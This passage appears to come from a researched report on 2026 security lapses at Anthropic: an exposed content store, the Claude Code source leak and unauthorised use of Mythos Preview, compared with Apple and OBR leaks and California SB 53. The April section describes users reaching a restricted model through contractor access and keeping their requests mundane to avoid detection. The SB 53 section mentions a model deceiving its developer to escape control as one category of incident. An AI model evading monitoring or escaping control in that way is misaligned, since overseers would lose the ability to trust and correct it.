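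The requests would cost almost nothing, since the Growth plan includes 250,000 uncached requests a month and a test that sent ten an hour would use about 7,400. A programmer might need a day to write the test for a private dataset and longer for a public one. After that, someone has to stay responsible for the alarms, including at night and before a launch, and have permission to close the store without waiting for the marketing team to agree.

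## Similar exposures, and what they show about Anthropic's security

On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune's first articles, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A week later, outsiders reportedly began using Mythos Preview without permission. Critics saw a pattern at a company that presents itself as unusually careful. But Apple and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) have made mistakes much like the one that exposed the Mythos drafts, and the OBR's mistake led to two published investigations.

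| Case | What outsiders could reach | How they found it | Published investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's content store, March 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished website files | By sending requests to the store | None known, only statements to the press |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | About 500,000 lines of source code | In a public software package; a post on X spread the news | None known, only statements to the press |
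| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | With a contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | Anthropic said it was investigating; no known result |
| Apple, 2018 | Names of new iPhones | In a public list of the website's pages | None known |
| Apple, 2025 | Internal code of the App Store website | A developer noticed it | None known |
| OBR, November 2025 | An economic forecast, before the Budget speech | By guessing the file's address | Two |

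### Apple's sitemap and App Store code

Nolan mentions two Apple cases in her article on the March lapse. A few hours before the 2018 iPhone launch, the new phones' names appeared in Apple's sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages, mainly for search engines. In late 2025, Apple released a redesigned App Store website with its debugging files still active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.

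Of Apple's two errors, the sitemap is the closer match for the Mythos draft. Both companies had prepared a launch on the system that runs their website, and part of it became readable before the announcement. Apple lost a few hours of secrecy, while Anthropic's draft came out 12 days before the official announcement. Nolan doesn't explain the cause of either Apple error any further, so they show that a large, secretive company can make this kind of mistake, but not whether Apple made it for the same reasons as Anthropic.

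### The OBR's forecast

The OBR, the UK's independent forecaster of the public finances, publishes its main forecast on Budget day after the Chancellor's speech, because traders could profit from seeing the figures early. On 26 November 2025, its web developer uploaded the PDF about an hour before the speech, to a draft area that everyone involved believed was closed to the public. Within minutes, Reuters was reporting figures from it.

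The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, apologised to Parliament that day and announced an investigation in *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025). The OBR published the results five days later in *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025). The investigators found no hostile cyber activity, according to the BBC (2025), and the OBR called the incident "the worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR". Journalists had guessed the PDF's address from those of earlier forecasts. Nation.Cymru reported that the OBR knew its addresses followed a pattern but had assumed its CMS, WordPress, would block access to the file.

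The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, then investigated at greater length. Its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) traces the fault to an add-on called Download Monitor. The add-on normally hides a file's real address and handles every download itself so that it can enforce a release time. The OBR's site used an option that let readers open PDFs in the browser. That option exposed the real address, as the add-on's documentation warned, and required a folder that anyone on the internet could read.

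Something very similar probably happened at Anthropic, where a setting that suited public material stayed in place after staff added something confidential. The main difference is that someone looking for the forecast had to guess its filename, whereas anyone who queried Anthropic's store could get a list of its files.

### What the OBR's logs established

The two investigations produced very different counts.

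| | First investigation, December 2025 | NCSC, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts before the upload | 44, from 7 IP addresses | 534, from 10 IP addresses |
| Successful downloads by 12:07 pm, when the developer renamed the file | 43, from 32 IP addresses | 20,547 complete downloads, from 10,762 IP addresses |
| Early downloads of the previous forecast, in March 2025 | 1 | 16 |

The first investigators did not have the logs from Cloudflare, which was delivering cached copies of the file. The OBR had no contract with Cloudflare and had to request the logs through its hosting company.

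The NCSC counted at least 24,701 downloads in total. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) describes all of these as full downloads, but the figure probably includes partial ones, because the NCSC's counts of complete downloads add up to 22,416 by the time the OBR restored the file that afternoon.

According to the logs, somebody's software had been requesting the expected address every 60 to 90 seconds since the afternoon before the Budget, with two long breaks. Using one of its IP addresses, it downloaded the first complete copy at 11:35 am, as soon as the file was there. Only 13 downloads had succeeded when Reuters published its first alert six minutes later, so most other readers came after the news was out.

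Even with good logs, the NCSC could only partly reconstruct the exposure. It estimated that at least 14,110 people had opened the file before the Chancellor finished speaking, but it could not identify them or count copies sent by email. It had no logs from before March 2025, so it could not rule out early access to older forecasts. It also could not determine when the setting had been changed.

The OBR's repair was also incomplete. Its staff put a password on the website and then renamed the file, but Cloudflare delivered another 1,869 complete copies, the last more than four hours later. Anthropic's first fix failed differently, by leaving old versions readable, but both organisations had removed the original without removing every copy.

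Anthropic has published no comparable figures. The OBR's first count of 43 illustrates why the choice of logs matters. If Anthropic checked only its own web server's logs, it missed every request that outsiders sent straight to Sanity.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the OBR is a public body and had leaked information that could move markets. Parliament expected an explanation, and the OBR later had to report on its progress. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) described interim arrangements for publishing through both its own site and GOV.UK, the government platform that the NCSC had recommended. Nobody had the same power over Anthropic. When a member of Congress asked the company for logs of later, more serious incidents involving its models, it did not release them, according to a September letter from Rep. Casar's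 office (2026).

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through NPM, a public registry of software packages, for programmers to install on their own computers. On 31 March, the company uploaded the original source code along with the finished program. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) attributes this to an internal debugging file that ended up in a routine update. Apple made a similar mistake with the App Store.

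The package exposed about 1,900 files. Ghaffary and Anderson reported in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that a post on X linking to the code had more than 30 million views. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

The code was the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and sets some of its limits. It did not include the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of Claude. Nolan thought this exposure could be more damaging than the one in March, because competitors could study how a very popular product worked. Paz, the LayerX researcher who had examined the Mythos draft, was more concerned that the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal systems fit together, which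 could help skilled attackers get around safeguards.

Anthropic made another mistake while trying to withdraw the code. Its copyright notices temporarily took down roughly 8,100 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, some of them legitimate, according to IANS Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026). The company said the scale was accidental and reversed most of the takedowns. Copies of the code were already circulating by then, as had happened with the Mythos draft.

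Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. He told Nolan that large companies usually have several checks before they release code, but that at Anthropic "a single misconfiguration or misclick" seemed to have been enough to expose it. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. Only the company can know, but its answer is not very reassuring, because it would mean that the source code got out even though staff followed the normal process.

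It was also the second such exposure. In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way, and Anthropic had taken it down, so the company had known about this kind of error for more than a year.

### The April access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source asked not to be named but supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

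One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and already had some access to the company's services. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices to work out where the new model was located. Hackers had stolen that information from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked the model for simple things such as websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they did this to escape Anthropic's notice.

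Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether the company had cut off the access. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since.

The March exposure probably contributed little or nothing to the group's access. In the published accounts, the useful information came from the contractor and the Mercor breach. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions the open content store only as an earlier lapse. Nothing Fortune described in the store would have revealed where the model was running. The draft did reveal the name Mythos, which may have helped people guess its location from the way Anthropic had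 named earlier models. But Anthropic announced the name on the day the group got in, so the leak gave the group at most 12 extra days to prepare.

### From a website to the protection of models

Critics argue that Anthropic keeps making basic errors because its processes are weak, and that this weakness could eventually endanger its models too. Axios wrote that the Claude Code leak "deepens questions about operational security". IANS Research thought Anthropic's distinction between human error and a security breach did little to reduce the damage.

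Anthropic said in March that the files did not involve its core infrastructure. That statement was about what strangers could read then, while the critics are worried about what the company might expose next, so both sides could be right.

The March exposure alone supports only modest conclusions. Anthropic apparently had no routine test that would have caught the problem, and its first fix was incomplete, though it reacted quickly to warnings.

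These exposures reveal little about how well Anthropic protects its model weights. The content store existed to publish material, whereas a company stores weights to keep them private, probably with different staff and much stricter controls. Anthropic has not explained how separate the two systems are. The errors at Apple and the OBR also suggest that such lapses happen at organisations with strong reasons to avoid them.

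Repeated leaks strengthen the critics' case. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies have weak checks on what they publish, and that 30% of those companies have an embarrassing leak in a given year, compared with 15% of companies with good checks. After one leak, the chance that a company has weak checks rises from 50% to 67%. After a second, unrelated leak, it rises to 80%. One leak is therefore weak evidence of poor checks, but several are stronger evidence, provided that they don't all have the same accidental cause.

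The two March leaks seem to have been technically unrelated, since one involved a CMS and the other a software package. But in both cases, internal material went into a publishing system and no final check stopped it. Together with the February 2025 leak, they are good evidence that Anthropic's checks on publication were too weak for its size and importance. The February 2025 leak is the strongest part of that evidence, because the company had already had a chance to learn from it.

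These exposures are still not evidence that anyone could steal a model. The April incident is more relevant, because Anthropic had promised to restrict access to Mythos Preview and apparently failed to do so from the first day, but the group used the model without copying it. In a later letter about vulnerabilities that AI discovers, Rep. Latta's office called the incident "not model-weight theft", but warned that restricted systems become targets soon after people learn what they can do.

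That warning suggests a small link between the website and the model's security, because the March leak let possible attackers learn a little earlier that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

The April leak also had a different cause, which was how Anthropic shared access rather than how it published text. A perfectly configured website would not have prevented it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic can't put all the blame on its contractors, because it chose them and decided what they could reach.

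### Representative Gottheimer's letter

On 2 April, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic House member who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* makes clear that the Claude Code leak prompted the letter, not the open content store. Gottheimer asked about the source code leaks and why Anthropic had weakened some of its internal safety policies.

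Gottheimer was concerned about national security. US defence and intelligence agencies had come to rely on Claude, and he warned in the letter that the country would lose an advantage if a rival replicated it. He was otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic and supported it in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Gottheimer's letter mentioned Mythos only as a future danger. He feared that hackers might use it for more attacks like those of the Chinese state-backed group that had misused Claude. Anthropic had not yet announced the model, so he almost certainly knew its name from the March leak. The letter is therefore evidence of how far news of the leak had spread, but not that Congress was investigating the CMS error.

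### Whether Anthropic had to report the exposure

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

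The March exposure made drafts about a model readable, which does not meet the definition of an incident in California's SB 53. The first kind of incident in the law is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

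Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one amendment to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. As a result, even the theft of a copy of Mythos's weights would not automatically require a report under the first category. The Claude Code leak did not qualify either. On the published facts, neither did the April access, since the group did not take the weights and nobody reported an injury.

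SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. This requirement does not extend to a company's marketing plans.

The public might not have learned much from a report to the state anyway. Under California's SB 53, incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an annual summary without names. The law left Anthropic free to decide how much to explain about the March exposure.
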